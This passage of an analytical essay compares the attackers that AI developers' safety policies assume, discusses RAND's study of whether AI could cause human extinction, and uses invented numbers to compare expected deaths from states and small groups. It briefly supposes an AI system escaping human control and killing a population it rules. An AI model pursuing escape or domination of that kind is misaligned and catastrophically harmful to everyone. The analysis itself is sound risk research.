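| Google DeepMind | People or groups with low to medium resources | State actors with ample resources |
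| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Microsoft | People with a scientific education, up to PhD level | Anyone from a low-skilled attacker to a well-resourced expert |
| OpenAI | Novices, experts and non-state actors | People acting alone and professional hackers |

Zhang found an explicit mention of state actors in only one of the twelve policies, Google DeepMind's. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attackers. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have published little or nothing on the subject. They arguably need such descriptions most, because they cannot undo a release.

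Companies do sometimes consider states as possible operators. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive tests it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A state programme is a more worrying operator than a student because it already has laboratories and staff.

#### Why the policies concentrate on novices

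Companies usually assess *marginal risk*, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do, so these policies should not be read as forecasts of who will attack. A government with its own weapons scientists may learn little from a chatbot, while a novice may learn a lot. Google DeepMind applies this reasoning in its policy, which states that attackers with low to medium resources would probably gain the most help with such weapons. The company is therefore right to focus on them, even if a state is more likely to build the weapon.

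Companies also have more power over novices, whose accounts they can ban, than over governments that train their own models. Novices are easier to test as well, because researchers can recruit them for a trial, which they can't do with a secret weapons programme. Governments are important customers, which gives companies a commercial reason not to list them as attackers, though there is no direct evidence that this affected the wording.

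State-linked operators were behind more than half of the cases in Anthropic's record of actual misuse, so the record looks very different from the company's policy. The two do not contradict each other, because most of those cases involved spying, surveillance or conventional weapons, while the policy is about preventing mass deaths. Which operator ranks first therefore depends heavily on the kind of harm being considered.

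The policies are even harder to compare because few of them explain what "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" means. Zhang proposes describing every imagined attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, which would make it clearer whom a safety test covers. However, all six describe an attacker's means rather than motive, so a company that used them would know what an attacker could do with its model but not whether any such attacker existed.

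### What an operator would need to kill everyone

The worst category in the Delphi survey starts at a million deaths, but extinction would take more than 8 billion. In 2025, a team of three at RAND studied whether AI could cause extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. It considered only whether an attempt could succeed and did not estimate how likely an attempt was.

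The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if someone launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the blasts, radiation and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, because people are so numerous and widely spread. If that is right, the state in Torres's example that misjudged how many missiles it could safely fire would cause an immense disaster, but probably not extinction.

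Disease was a more plausible threat. But even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. Isolated communities would be especially likely to survive, so an attacker would have to keep killing people after society had collapsed. The team could not rule out extinction this way. It did find that extremely powerful greenhouse gases could cause extinction, although it was unclear what AI would add to that danger. Making enough of these gases would take a large chemical industry, which no cult has.

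According to excerpts in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of these scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". The team also listed four things an AI system would need to succeed. The table applies these requirements to human operators. Its entries for states and small groups are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

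| Requirement | A powerful state | A small group |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | Very unlikely | Rare, but it has existed |
| Control of the physical systems that create the threat | Often | Almost never |
| The ability to win people's help and avoid detection | Plausible, behind military secrecy | Easier for a small plot than for an industrial one |
| Machines that keep working after the people who maintain them have died | Not yet | Not yet |

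States lack a motive to cause human extinction, and small groups that have one lack nearly everything else they would need. AI could help with some of this, for instance by helping a group hack into industrial systems, but the group would still need machines that could complete the extinction after the power stations had stopped. The RAND findings therefore support Kallenborn and Ackerman's judgement that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause extinction. The findings are less reassuring about mass harm, because an attack far short of extinction could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

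Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* criticizes the study, arguing that whoever first gained control of the world could then kill its population even with simple technology. This is a good objection to any study that treats extinction as a single attack from which people can hide, because survivors would find it much harder to hide from a power that already ruled everywhere and had no need to hurry. But a human ruler would want living subjects, so the objection is more persuasive about an AI system that had escaped human control.

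### A worked comparison of states and small groups

The expected-harm formula shows what it would take for small groups to become as dangerous as states. Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that some state tries to kill a very large part of humanity once in a thousand years, has a 10% chance of succeeding, and kills a billion people if it does. The expected harm is:

**0.001 × 0.1 × 1,000,000,000 = 100,000 deaths a year**

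Suppose also that small groups together make one attempt every ten years. Each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding and kills a million people if it does:

**0.1 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 10 deaths a year**

The groups try 100 times as often as the state, but the state is still 10,000 times as dangerous. The next table shows what happens if AI helps only the groups.

| Invented case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
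|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 billion | 100,000 |
| Small groups without AI | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1 million | 10 |
| AI raises the groups' chance of success | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| AI raises their chance of success and the death toll | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 million | 100,000 |

If the groups became a hundred times more likely to succeed, their expected harm would still be only 1% of the state's. To match the state, they would also have to kill a hundred times as many people with each success. Better advice from a chatbot might help raise their chance of success, but killing that many more people would require a different class of weapon, probably a contagious one.

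The example is biased towards the claim that AI favours small groups, because it leaves the state's figures unchanged. AI could also make a state more likely to attack, for example by letting a desperate ruler act without officers who might refuse. If the state's attempt rate doubled, its expected harm would rise to 200,000 deaths a year, twice that of the groups with AI.

Two operators can also cause the same average number of deaths per year but pose different dangers. In the final case, a small group carries out a successful attack about once in 1,000 years, while the state does so once in 10,000 years but kills ten times as many people. Someone who cares most about avoiding extinction would worry more about the state, because a billion deaths would bring humanity closer to extinction. The comparison also leaves out domination, which the formula cannot measure.

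#### Which inputs are least known

The state's attempt rate is probably the least certain number. No government is known to have tried to kill a billion people since nuclear weapons appeared in 1945, but 81 years without an attempt is weak evidence about something so rare. If attempts occur at random at a steady rate *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in 81 years is:

**e^(−81*r*)**

That chance falls to 5% only when *r* reaches about 0.037, or one attempt every 27 years. The record is therefore compatible with any rate from zero to about 37 times the one in the example. Evidence about motive suggests the true rate is much nearer the bottom of this range, but isn't precise enough to estimate it.

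How often groups make attempts is somewhat better known. Aum Shinrikyo and RISE both planned to kill enormous numbers of people, which makes two such groups since 1972, or about one every 27 years. Police may have stopped others without saying so, and AI could encourage people who would once have given up. An estimate of one attempt a decade might be several times too high or too low, but any estimate for states would be much less reliable.

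Their chance of success and the resulting death toll are harder to estimate, because no small group has killed a million people and the trials with novices measured only parts of the task. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns of the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. A forecaster would put the maximum death toll in the thousands if they looked only at terrorism's record, but might put it in the billions if they looked only at what a disease could do in theory.

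Carpenter and colleagues add that analysts cannot give many possible AI catastrophes a probability because no one has thought of them yet. They propose that one team write detailed stories of possible disasters and that insurance specialists independently estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The American government already requires insurers to do something similar by estimating their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. The proposal would probably improve estimates of damage more than estimates of motive, because an insurer can work out what a radioactive bomb would do to Atlanta but has no special knowledge of whether a foreign ruler wants to use one.

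Great uncertainty about the risk from small groups does not justify assuming that it is low. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that AI has left the groups' chance of success at 0.0001 or raised it to 0.01. The average is 0.00505. With one attempt every ten years and 100 million deaths per success, the expected harm is 50,500 deaths a year, about half the worst-case figure of 100,000.
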